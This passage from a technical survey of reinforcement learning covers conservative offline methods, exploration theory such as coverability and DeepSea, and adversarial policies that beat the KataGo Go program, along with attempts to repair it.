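Kostrikov and colleagues compared IQL with Brandfonbrener and colleagues' one-step method, which improves on the data-gathering policy only once. In a small U-shaped maze with one perfect route and 99 random walks in the data, the one-step method's values faded too fast with distance from the goal, and its policy was poor. IQL's values were close to optimal. The standard datasets show the same pattern:

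| Average score, results from 2021 | Imitation | One-step | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, nine datasets | 51.9 | 76.1 | 77.6 | 76.9 |
| AntMaze, six datasets | 16.7 | 20.9 | 50.6 | 63.0 |

On the walking and hopping robots, where the data include many nearly optimal episodes, one round of improvement works about as well as many. In the mazes, the agent has to join parts of different episodes, which it does through repeated bootstrapping. IQL trained in about a quarter of the time CQL took. After IQL gathered its own data for another million steps, its AntMaze average rose from about 62 to 79.

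In IQL, the parameter τ sets how cautious the value estimates are. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.9 for the mazes and 0.7 for the other robot tasks. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that setting τ too high cut IQL's total score by 16.2%, and leaving out reward normalisation cut it by 17.2%.

### The cost of caution

A penalty can lower good estimates along with bad ones. Kim and Oh (2026) address this in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by training conservative estimates towards targets that span several recorded steps. These targets keep the estimates closer to the values of the data-gathering policy, so the penalty can be weaker. Their method consistently beat one-step methods on the standard D4RL datasets.

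Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question the use of a penalty in offline methods that learn models of the environment. Many of these methods train several models on the data, let the agent practise in imagined episodes, and subtract a penalty λ × U from each imagined reward, where U is how much the models disagree. A strong penalty amounts to preparing the agent for nearly the worst environment that fits the data. Ni and colleagues instead have the agent maximise its average return over all the environments that fit.

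In their first example, an agent chooses between two levers 100 times. One lever pays 1 half the time, and the data only include pulls of that lever. The models' predictions differ about ten times as much for the unrecorded lever as for the recorded one. With a strong penalty, the agent always pulls the recorded lever. Without a penalty, it learns to try the other lever briefly and then keep whichever pays more. If it tries the other lever ten times and that lever pays 20% of the time, its expected total falls from 50 to about 47. If that lever pays 90% of the time and the agent stays with it, the total rises to about 90.

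This is consistent with the argument that fixed data can't reveal the value of an unrecorded action. The agent learns that value during use, by trying the action. It can do so with little risk because a bad pull does little harm and the next pull starts fresh. A robot that falls over or a patient given the wrong drug can't simply start again, and Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

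Their full algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 models and uses one of them throughout each imagined episode. The agent has a memory, so it can learn within an episode which kind of environment it is in. Without a penalty, overestimation again becomes the main danger, and long imagined episodes turned out to remedy it. A target that adds up H imagined rewards gives the final bootstrapped estimate a weight of γ^H, which at γ = 0.99 is 0.95 after five steps and 0.08 after 256. An imagined episode stops when the models disagree more than they do on any recorded pair, and it often runs for 64 to 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues used a stricter limit, which shortened the episodes, value estimates rose sharply and the average score on 12 walking and hopping datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. NEUBAY therefore still relies on a measure of uncertainty, but uses it to decide when to end an imagined episode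 rather than to lower rewards.

On those 12 datasets, the best conservative method averaged 83.6 and CQL averaged 61.6. NEUBAY set a new best average on seven of the 33 datasets tested, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 7 datasets with middling behaviour and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage.

Adding the penalty back to NEUBAY shows how much its strength matters:

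| Penalty strength λ | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 walking and hopping datasets | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| 4 AntMaze datasets | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The averages hide large differences. On medium Hopper data, a well-chosen penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty strength, λ, varied between datasets, which is a serious problem for offline learning. Ni and colleagues tuned NEUBAY's settings by running the resulting policies in the real environment, as is common for the methods they compare it with. Someone with only a fixed dataset can't choose λ this way, so benchmark scores for both cautious and uncautious methods are probably better than that person would get.

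### Staying close to a reference policy

Another form of caution charges the policy for departing from a fixed reference policy. At each step, the agent's reward falls by

(1/η) × log(policy's probability of a / reference policy's probability of a)

The average of this penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's policy and the reference policy, divided by η. A smaller η keeps the agent's policy closer to the reference. In Q-learning, the maximum over next actions becomes a smooth maximum weighted by the reference policy's probabilities, so an action that the reference policy never takes can't affect the target.

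Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, proved that KL regularisation reduces how much data a table-based learner needs. The number of samples grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², where ε is the permitted loss, so cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times. An ordinary greedy policy can switch completely from one action to another after a tiny change in the estimates, whereas a KL-regularised policy shifts gradually. Near the regularised policy's optimum, a small shift causes a loss proportional to the square of the shift. Estimation errors shrink as 1/√n with n samples, so the loss shrinks as 1/n.

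Their first algorithm achieves this rate without pessimism, but its bound contains the factor exp(ηH(H + 1)) for a task of H steps. With H = 10, that factor is about 60,000 at η = 0.1 and 6 × 10⁴⁷ at η = 1. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty removes the exponential factor and keeps the faster rate. So, at least in these bounds, pessimism still helps when there is already a KL penalty.

The faster rate also applies to an easier goal, because ε is the distance from the regularised optimal policy, not from the policy that would be best without the KL penalty. Approaching that policy generally requires η to grow in proportion to 1/ε, which brings the second algorithm's bound back to 1/ε². The data must also cover every action the reference policy might take in the states that the regularised optimal policy visits. This holds automatically if the reference policy gathered the data.

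### Long tasks and more data

Enough data can overcome poor coverage, but coverage is not the only obstacle. In the 2025 experiments that included the combination lock, Park and colleagues found that many offline methods stopped improving well below the maximum score as the datasets grew. They attribute this mainly to the length of the tasks. Their own method, SHARSA, shortens the chain of bootstrapped targets. It scaled best and reached the highest final scores of the methods they evaluated.

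Targets that span n recorded steps shorten the chain only by a factor of n, as *Transitive RL* (2025) points out. That paper proposes a divide-and-conquer rule for tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal. If the value of being d steps from a goal is γ^d, then for any intermediate state w

V(start, goal) ≥ V(start, w) × V(w, goal)

and the two sides are equal when w lies on a shortest route. A learner can therefore estimate the value of a long route by multiplying the values of its halves. For a goal 4,096 steps away, one-step updates need about 4,096 rounds to carry the value back, and 64-step targets need 64. Repeated doubling needs 12 at best, since 2¹² = 4,096. *GTRL* (2026) gives the general comparison, which is growth in proportion to the distance against growth with its logarithm.

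The order of learning matters here as it did in the seven-state tree. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) introduces DCRL, which splits each recorded episode into a binary tree of segments and learns the short segments before the long ones built from them. DCRL estimated values over long distances substantially more precisely than Transitive RL did. But splitting recorded episodes yields only the values of the routes that the data-gathering policy took. To find better routes, DCRL adds a second objective that carries values over several steps and between episodes. It therefore depends again on bootstrapping to join episodes.

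These methods rely on the product rule, which holds because reaching a goal is a shortest-path problem. A task that gives rewards along the way has no such rule. Shorter chains also don't supply missing transitions. If no recorded step connects two parts of a maze, the data can't show whether a route between them exists.

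## Exploring in order to cover the state space

An agent that can act can find out whether a route exists by trying it. It still has to decide where to look, and if its values are wrong, it may avoid the places where it would discover the mistake.

### The DeepSea grid

DeepSea, a standard test of exploration, is an N × N grid. In the version that Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) use in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent starts in the top-left corner and at each step moves down one row and either left or right. Each move right gives a reward of −0.01/N, and each move left gives 0. The only positive reward is 1, for moving right from the bottom-right corner.

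With N = 20, the agent gets the reward only if it chooses right 20 times in a row. An agent that acts at random does this about once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 episodes.

Suppose every estimate in a table starts at zero, there is no discounting, and the agent has tried every state-action pair except the one that gives the reward. The grid has 210 reachable states, so the agent has tried 419 of the 420 pairs. It estimates the value of moving left as 0 and the value of moving right as −0.0005, and these estimates satisfy every recorded Bellman equation exactly. The true value of moving right from the start is 0.9905, which is the reward minus the penalties for 19 moves.

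Learning these values makes the search harder. The agent now prefers to go left, and if it acts at random 10% of the time, it moves right with probability 0.05 at each step. At that rate, it moves right 20 times in a row about once in 10²⁶ episodes.

Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, call random deviations of this kind dithering. An agent that explores only when the action itself will reveal something has no reason to repeat the first move right in DeepSea, because that move reveals nothing after the first attempt. Osband and colleagues argue that efficient learning requires deep exploration, in which the agent accepts losses over several steps to reach information at the end. According to *ISL* (2019), agents without deep exploration need on the order of 2^N episodes to solve DeepSea, while the best possible explorer needs on the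 order of N. For N = 20, the bottom row has 40 state-action pairs and each episode tries one of them, so trying everything takes at least 40 episodes.

### Optimism and the Bellman equation

Now suppose every estimate in the table starts at 1, the highest possible return. After the agent has tried the same 419 pairs, the untried pair still has its initial value. Bellman updates carry that value back up the diagonal, so the estimated value of moving right from the start is again 0.9905. In its next episode, the agent goes straight to the untried pair.

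An agent that starts with no data and recomputes its table after each episode also does well. Until it finds the reward, it always values a route to an untried pair above any route it knows, so it tries at least one new pair in every episode. The search takes at most 420 episodes instead of about a million. This optimism about untried pairs is the opposite of the pessimism that suits a fixed dataset.

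When outcomes are random, one visit isn't enough, so the agent adds a bonus b(s, a) that shrinks with the number of visits n, for example in proportion to 1/√n:

Q⁺(s, a) = r(s, a) + b(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q⁺(s′, a′)]

The bonus takes the place of the Bellman error in the value-error formula. The amount by which Q⁺ exceeds the true value of the agent's policy is therefore the discounted sum of the bonuses along its route. A bonus of 1 that lies 19 steps ahead adds 0.83 to the value of the first step at γ = 0.99, and 0.14 at γ = 0.9. Either is far more than the 0.0095 that the moves cost. Exploration then proceeds in a loop:

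1. The agent computes Q⁺ from its data and follows the action with the highest value in each state.
2. The route leads it to pairs with few visits, even if it has to pass through many familiar ones first.
3. The new visits shrink the bonuses there, and the next round of updates lowers the values of the states that lead to them.
4. Another route now looks best, unless the one it just took really pays.

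The coupling between estimates that spread an error from one missing pair across the corridor here tells the agent where the missing pair is.

Osband and colleagues get a similar effect from randomness. Before each episode, their agent randomly draws one value function from those that are plausible given the data, then follows it until the episode ends. The value of a rarely visited state-action pair varies widely across draws, so some draws will lead the agent towards it. The agent must keep the same draw for the whole episode, because drawing a new one at every step would be a form of dithering.

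Tests of randomised values on DeepSea gave mixed results. *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2021) perturbs the training targets several times and takes the highest result. This method matched a bonus method on a 10 × 10 grid, a fairly easy test because random play succeeds there once in 1,024 episodes. *Exploration-Enhanced POLITEX* (2019) uses a version of DeepSea with larger penalties and rewards, on which Osband and colleagues' method settled on always going left as the grid grew.

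High initial values are also hard to maintain when states share parameters. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann et al., 2026) repeatedly picks random states and moves their value estimates a small fraction of the way towards a baseline. When values are stored in a table, the estimate for a state-action pair that the agent stops visiting ends up at the baseline, and a high baseline draws the agent back. Störck and colleagues designed the method for environments that change over time and tested its use for exploration only briefly. The method also needs a way to generate realistic states, which is difficult when the states are images.

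### Bonuses on rewards and bonuses on values

Many deep-learning methods add the bonus to the reward of each recorded transition. Wahab and colleagues point out that such a bonus is retroactive, because the agent can compute it only after making the transition. It encourages the agent to return to an unfamiliar place, but not to try an action for the first time. In a table, a programmer can give untried state-action pairs high initial values, but a network's estimate for an untried pair may happen to be low. If the agent instead adds the bonus to the estimated value when it chooses an action, the bonus can be high before the agent has tried the pair.

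Their method, Value Bonuses with Ensemble errors (VBE), obtains this bonus from invented learning problems whose answers are known in advance:

1. Draw a network f with random weights and keep it fixed.
2. Give each recorded transition the invented reward f(s, a) − γf(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent's main value function prefers in s′. By the Bellman equation, f is exactly the value function for this reward.
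3. Train a second network on the invented rewards by ordinary bootstrapping.
4. Use the gap between the two networks at (s, a) as the bonus. With several such pairs of networks, use the largest gap.
5. Choose the action with the highest sum of estimated value and scaled bonus.

The gap between the trained network's value and f is a value error, which an agent normally can't measure. Suppose γ = 0.9, and f is 3 at one state-action pair and 2 at the next, so the invented reward is 3 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.2. If the agent has never tried the second pair, the network may give it a value of 5. The target for the first pair is then 1.2 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.7, so its bonus is 5.7 − 3 = 2.7, however often the agent has visited that pair. The bonus disappears only when the agent visits the second pair and the network's estimate of its value improves.

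To test coverage alone, Wahab and colleagues removed the rewards from DeepSea and counted the states that each method visited in 10,000 episodes. On a 50 × 50 grid, which has 1,275 reachable states, every method soon reached about 300, and then they diverged:

| Method | What encourages exploration | Coverage of the 50 × 50 grid |
|---|---|---|
| VBE | Errors of bootstrapped networks, added to values | All states |
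| Bootstrapped DQN | One of several value functions, drawn for each episode | Incomplete, though complete at sizes 30 and 35 |
| VBE without bootstrapping | Errors of networks fitted directly to f | Incomplete, and below bootstrapped DQN |
| Random network distillation (RND) | Reward bonus from the error in predicting a random network | Slow growth after about 300 |
| Anti-concentrated confidence bounds (ACB) | Reward bonus from an ensemble | Almost no growth after about 300 |
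| DQN with a fixed random offset | A single randomised value function | Almost no growth after about 300 |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions of VBE, of which only the bootstrapped one covered the grid. Both give untried actions a bonus, but the bootstrapped version also carries bonuses back from later states.

The weak results for RND and ACB depend partly on the set-up. The original versions of both use a different learning algorithm, which chooses actions with some randomness, and they visited many more states, though still not all. In another comparison, with linear value functions, Wahab and colleagues computed the targets using the policy that includes the bonus, and RND and ACB then outperformed VBE. This is likely because a distant reward bonus propagates back to earlier states only if the policy used in the target leads towards it. The results therefore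 support bonuses that reach untried state-action pairs and propagate backwards, but they don't show that reward bonuses must fail.

When the environments had rewards, VBE learned fastest and finished best on all four small tasks, including DeepSea. The results on six Atari games, with three runs each, were less clear. VBE beat bootstrapped DQN on all six and was roughly level with RND, but ACB overtook VBE on Gravitar. No method did well on Private Eye.

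### Coverability

DeepSea's difficulty for random play comes from its 2²⁰ action sequences, but an optimistic table solves it in a few hundred episodes. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define a quantity that helps explain the difference. Coverability is the smallest all-policy concentrability coefficient that any single distribution of data could achieve for the problem:

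C_cov = min over data distributions of [max over policies and pairs of (policy's share) / (data's share)]

The ratio is computed separately for each step of the task, and the worst step is used. Concentrability describes a dataset, whereas coverability describes the environment and the set of policies under consideration.

A simpler way to calculate it is to add up, over all state-action pairs at a given step, the highest probability with which any policy can reach each pair. If the data contain each pair in proportion to its highest probability, no ratio can exceed the sum. Conversely, if some distribution keeps every ratio below C, each pair's highest probability is at most C times its share of the data. The shares add up to 1, so the sum is at most C.

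At the last step of the 20 × 20 DeepSea grid, the agent can reach each of the 40 state-action pairs with certainty, so C_cov is 40. In a tree where 20 binary choices lead to separate endings, C_cov is 1,048,576. Both tasks have the same number of action sequences, but in DeepSea many of them lead to the same state.

An online learner doesn't know the ideal distribution, and Xie and colleagues prove that it doesn't need to. They analyse an optimistic algorithm called GOLF, which keeps every candidate value function that has a small squared Bellman error on the data so far. Before each episode, it picks the candidate with the highest value at the start and follows that candidate's policy. The argument has four parts:

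1. Q∗ very probably remains among the candidates, so the chosen candidate promises at least as much as the best policy can deliver.
2. If the episode's policy falls short of the best one, it falls at least as far short of its own promise. By the value-error formula, the candidate must have Bellman errors at pairs this policy visits.
3. The candidate fits the earlier data, so large errors are possible only where those data are thin.
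4. Coverability limits how many visits the learner can make to such places. Xie and colleagues count a pair as sufficiently explored once its expected visits reach C_cov times its share of the ideal data. At each step of the task, the visits made before that point add up to at most 2C_cov over all pairs.

In DeepSea's last row, the ideal share is 1/40, so the threshold is a single visit, and at most 40 episodes can end at a pair that is new to the learner. After T episodes of H steps, the average loss per episode is at most of the order

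H × √(C_cov × log|F| / T)

where |F| is the number of candidate functions, total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the formula leaves out smaller logarithmic factors. With everything else equal, the separate endings of the tree require about 26,000 times as many episodes as DeepSea. The theorem assumes Bellman completeness, and Xie and colleagues leave open whether realizability would be enough.

Irrelevant detail doesn't raise coverability. If the agent sees DeepSea through a camera and a television is playing in the background, the number of possible images is enormous. But the agent's actions don't affect the television, so C_cov is still at most 40.

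### Why some offline conditions fail online

Pessimistic tabular methods need only single-policy coverage. A distribution with such coverage exists for every problem, even the tree with a million endings, because the best policy's own visits cover that policy perfectly, with a coefficient of 1. Its existence therefore doesn't show that an online learner can succeed. A dataset from the best policy helps because it contains the route, which an online learner has to find for itself.

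Another weaker condition requires only that the data expose the Bellman errors of the candidate functions. As a simplified example, suppose one ending of the tree gives a reward of 1 and each candidate places that reward at a different ending. Records of the rewarded ending are enough to reject every wrong candidate. A learner without those records has to search the endings one by one.

Xie and colleagues prove a general version of this for tasks with two actions and a complete function class. Even when some distribution satisfies the weaker condition with coefficient C, an online learner may need at least on the order of as many episodes as the smallest of the number of states, an exponential in H and an exponential in C. Their construction averages coverage over the steps of the task, so a condition that holds at each step separately might still be enough.

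### L1-Coverage as a goal

Coverability explains when exploration can succeed, but doesn't give the agent something to maximise. Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, propose such an objective for an agent that explores without any reward, so that its data will serve for whatever task comes later. The agent builds a collection of policies and gathers data by picking one at random for each episode. L1-Coverage scores the collection, with lower scores being better:

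max over policies π of the average, over π's visits, of (π's share) / (collection's share + ε × π's share)

The ratio resembles concentrability, but the score averages it over a policy's visits instead of taking the largest value. Suppose 99% of a policy's visits are to a pair that makes up 50% of the collection's data, and 1% are to a pair that makes up 0.01%. The largest ratio is 100, while the average with ε = 0 is 0.99 × 1.98 + 0.01 × 100, or about 3. The small number ε caps every ratio at 1/ε, so pairs that are very hard to reach don't dominate the score.

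Amortila and colleagues prove that data with a low score support ordinary offline learning for any later reward, and that the best achievable score is at most C_cov. This bound depends on the score being an average rather than a worst case. Xie and colleagues' definition does not require the ideal data to come from running policies, and in some environments with a coverability of at most 2, no collection of policies achieves a finite worst-case ratio.

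If the transition probabilities are known, the agent can build the collection one policy at a time. Each round rewards a pair according to

(share in a reference distribution) / (total share in the policies so far + C × share in the reference distribution)

where C is the reference distribution's concentrability coefficient. For DeepSea's last row, with an even reference distribution and C = 40, an unvisited pair earns (1/40)/(0 + 1) = 0.025. Once one policy always goes there, it earns half as much, so the next policy goes elsewhere. Because each round is an ordinary reward-maximisation problem, standard reinforcement learning methods can solve it.

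When the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent alternates between estimating them and computing a collection of policies for its estimated model. Either the collection covers the real environment or the data it gathers improve the model. Amortila and colleagues prove a bound on the number of episodes that is proportional to H⁸C_cov³/ε⁴, apart from logarithmic factors and the size of the model class. At ε = 0.1, this expression is about 10¹⁹ for the 20 × 20 DeepSea grid, far more than the million episodes random play needs. For a 100 × 100 grid, it is about 10²⁷, compared with 10³⁰ for random play. The bound shows that the number of episodes needn't grow exponentially, and Amortila and colleagues expect the powers can be reduced.

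Their experiment used MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. They divided positions and speeds into cells and counted how many cells each method's policies reached. L1-Coverage reached about twice as many as either uniform random actions or MaxEnt, which maximises the entropy (evenness) of visits, and only L1-Coverage explored both hills. MaxEnt's visits had higher entropy than L1-Coverage's but reached fewer cells, so entropy may be a poor guide to coverage. The experiment is a small proof of concept that used a simple environment and the planning version of the algorithm.

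*From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (Gu, Mitra and Javidi, 2026) defines a family of exploration objectives with one adjustable number, ρ. The designer weights each state-action pair by importance, and the benefit of a little more data on a pair is (weight / current share of the data)^ρ. If one pair's ratio is 10 and another's is 2, the first gets 5 times the priority at ρ = 1, 25 times at ρ = 2 and nearly 10 million times at ρ = 10. Raising ρ therefore shifts exploration from spreading effort over all the pairs to concentrating on those least covered relative to their weights. The analysis assumes known transition probabilities and policies that can reach every pair.

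### Combining a fixed dataset with new interaction

Agents often have some recorded data and can also collect more, and the two sources can cover different states. If a learner acting on its value function does worse than some good policy, the shortfall is at most the amount by which the value function underrates the good policy plus the amount by which it overrates the learner's own. By the value-error formula, the underrating depends on Bellman errors along the good policy's route, which the recorded data can cover. The overrating depends on Bellman errors along the learner's route, which new episodes cover automatically.

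In DeepSea, one recorded walk to the reward is enough to cover a good policy. The walk contains 20 state-action pairs, and if the learner overrates some of the other 400, it will try them and correct its estimates, much as the Atari agents improved when part of their data came from their own play. A dataset with every pair except the rewarding one is far larger but covers no good policy, so the learner needs optimism to find the missing pair.

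Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024) turn this division of work into a general procedure called H₂O in *Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning*. H₂O runs an existing offline algorithm on all the data so far, follows the resulting policy, adds the new records and repeats. The fixed dataset has to cover only a high-quality policy. They show that several known offline algorithms meet the conditions for H₂O to work.

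The GLOW algorithm is for learners with no recorded data. It replaces Bellman completeness with the assumption that the learner can represent the ratio between any two policies' visits. GLOW needs a reasonable number of samples but too much computation to be practical. A related algorithm avoids much of that computation when it has a suitable dataset, because it doesn't have to search through all plausible value functions for the most optimistic one.

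### The costs of exploration

An agent can practise for millions of episodes in a simulator, but Osband and colleagues note that data from real systems are costly. According to Störck and colleagues, a factory usually has only one copy of a machine, so it can't divide the trials among several. Exploration also lowers performance while it lasts. In *Exploration-Enhanced POLITEX*, the agent followed a fixed policy of going right for part of each run, and these stretches still left one version of the method with a net cost on the larger grids.

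Optimism also leads an agent to try actions whose results nobody has seen. In the example with three torques, an optimistic robot would apply full torque and fall. Under Xie and colleagues' theorem, the fall counts as the loss of one episode, because the next episode starts afresh. This is reasonable for a simulated robot, but not for a patient or a machine that breaks.

Much of what an explorer learns may not matter for the task. The best route through the 20 × 20 grid visits 20 of the 210 states, but an agent that explores without a reward has to learn about all of them. Even with a reward, the right amount of exploration varies by task. Wahab and colleagues found that larger bonuses and ensembles helped in River Swim, where the large reward lies far upstream, but hurt in Puddle World and MountainCar.

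A bonus can also direct effort to the wrong uncertainty. Luong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Driven Exploration*, give an example with three levers that the agent has pulled 40 times each:

| Lever | True average | Spread of rewards (standard deviation) | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

With a bonus of 1/√n, the first lever's optimistic estimate is 0.42 + 0.16 = 0.58. The second lever's average alone is higher, so the agent never returns to the first lever, even though it is the best. A larger bonus would eventually bring the agent back, but only after more pulls of two levers whose values it already knew almost exactly. Luong and colleagues instead choose the pull that should most reduce the variance of the final decision. That reduction depends on how noisy the lever is and how strongly its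 estimate affects the decision.

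## Go programs trained by self-play

A program that learns Go by playing against itself generates all its own data. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties, and whoever occupies or surrounds more points at the end wins. Self-play has produced programs far stronger than the best human players, but much weaker programs can still beat these self-trained programs by leading them into positions that rarely occur in their own games.

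### Training on finished games

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which became the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network mainly outputs a probability for each possible move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance of winning (the value). KataGo starts from random play and chooses the moves for both sides. In its 19-day main run, it played 4.2 million games.

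The value output learns to predict the game's final result from every position in the game. This target is an undiscounted Monte Carlo return, so it involves no bootstrapping. Some critics for large language models learn from final outcomes in the same way. A single win or loss shows little about which part of the board decided the game, so KataGo also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point, using targets from the finished game.

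Other targets do depend on estimates of later positions. The policy output learns to match the moves that a tree search explored most, and the search relies on the value output's estimates for positions further ahead. Later versions of KataGo also have auxiliary outputs that predict the search's estimates over the next few turns.

Training on game results keeps errors in value estimates from spreading through the training targets, but the results still depend on how both sides play. Suppose KataGo's network rates a large group as safe when it can be captured. In self-play, both sides use that network, so the attacker may never try the capture. The group's owner then wins, and the result matches the network's estimate. The estimate is accurate for KataGo playing itself, but wrong against an opponent who captures the group.

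KataGo explores during training. At the current position, the search takes 75% of each move's prior probability from the network and 25% from random noise, and it gives unlikely moves a minimum number of tries. This helps it find a good single move that the network underrates. A plan that succeeds only after many coordinated moves is harder to find this way. Agents that explored DeepSea by acting at random had the same difficulty.

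### How tree search carries errors back

To choose a move, KataGo builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. Each walk through the tree starts at the current position and repeatedly picks the move c with the highest score:

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √(total visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to c)

P(c) is the policy output's probability for the move, and V(c) is the average estimate over all the positions explored after it, from the point of view of the player choosing. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that estimate in the average for every move on the path. KataGo normally plays the move with the most visits.

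The search therefore makes decisions in familiar positions depend on estimates for unfamiliar ones. For example, one move in an ordinary position might let the opponent start a plan that will capture a large group. If the network gives the unfamiliar positions after that move a 99% chance of winning, and those after a safe alternative 95%, the search prefers the losing move. More training data on the current position would not correct this.

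More search helps only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. Wu notes that when all moves look equally good, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to P(c), the prior probability that the network assigns to each move. Suppose the opponent's plan needs two moves with a prior of 1% each, and the network's evaluation reflects the danger only after both. Even if the search always picks the right replies in between, it sends about one visit in 10,000 down this path. That averages less than one visit in a search of 4,096, but about 1,000 in a search of 10 million. If the plan needs four such moves, even a search of 10 million visits will probably miss it.

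The average also falls slowly at first after the search finds the danger. If 41 of 4,096 explored positions have a correct estimate of 1% and the rest have a wrong estimate of 99%, the average is still 98%. The search then visits the opponent's good reply more often, and the average falls further.

### An opponent trained against KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries specifically to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network on any position but could not see the network's weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones that searched more.

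Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by inducing it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a rule restricting when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a second adversary against the protected version, using at most about 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. It also beat KataGo without the extra rule:

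| KataGo's search visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman at somewhat more than 128 visits per move. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it did not beat KataGo by being better at Go in general.

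The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large group that forms a ring around a smaller group of its opponent's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the group.

An Atari agent can reach unfamiliar states through its own mistakes, but here an opponent leads the program into them on purpose. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman self-play programs, without training against them.

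### Why rings cause trouble

In the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu offers an explanation based on both scarce data and the network's design. He estimates that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. They occur in nearly every game that the adversary wins.

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points. Wu suggests that it learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works for a line of stones or a branching group because the totals stop at the ends, but in a ring they can keep circulating. After two laps, a ring with five liberties might be counted as having ten, making it look much safer than it is. A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted, and self-play did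 little to train the network to do this.

The evidence that rings matter is good, because the misjudgement consistently disappeared when Wu edited a position to break the ring, even if the smaller group inside stayed surrounded. The counting method is a hypothesis, though Wu was more than 70% confident that it was broadly right, or at least that network design and scarce data were the main causes of the misjudgement.

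### Three attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary won steadily less often, and it won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against that network when the network used 4,096 visits.

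Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. They trained new adversaries against each repaired program:

| Repaired program | Visits per move | New adversary's method | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% |
| The same | 4,096 | Ring | 65% |
| KataGo with added positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | Ring | 75% |
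| The same | 65,536 | Ring | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 512 | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 81% |
| The same | 4,096 | Ring, from the ninth-round adversary | 59% |
| The same | 65,536 | Ring, from the ninth-round adversary | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then prevents KataGo from capturing back. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network's input includes the moves that the rule forbids.

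For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the program and training an adversary. In each round, 18% of the program's games were against the latest adversary, and the rest were self-play. The program soon won more than 95% of games against that adversary at 256 visits, but the next adversary usually found another way to win, at least when the program did little search. The repair also seems to have made the program somewhat weaker at ordinary play, since the original network won 66% of games against the final program when both used 4,096 visits.

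This repair did make some attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The ninth-round adversary did better at high visits, and its training used about a quarter as much computation as the program's.

The third repair replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer from scratch by self-play and estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. The adversary in the table is the original one after further training against the transformer.

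### Missing data or poor generalisation

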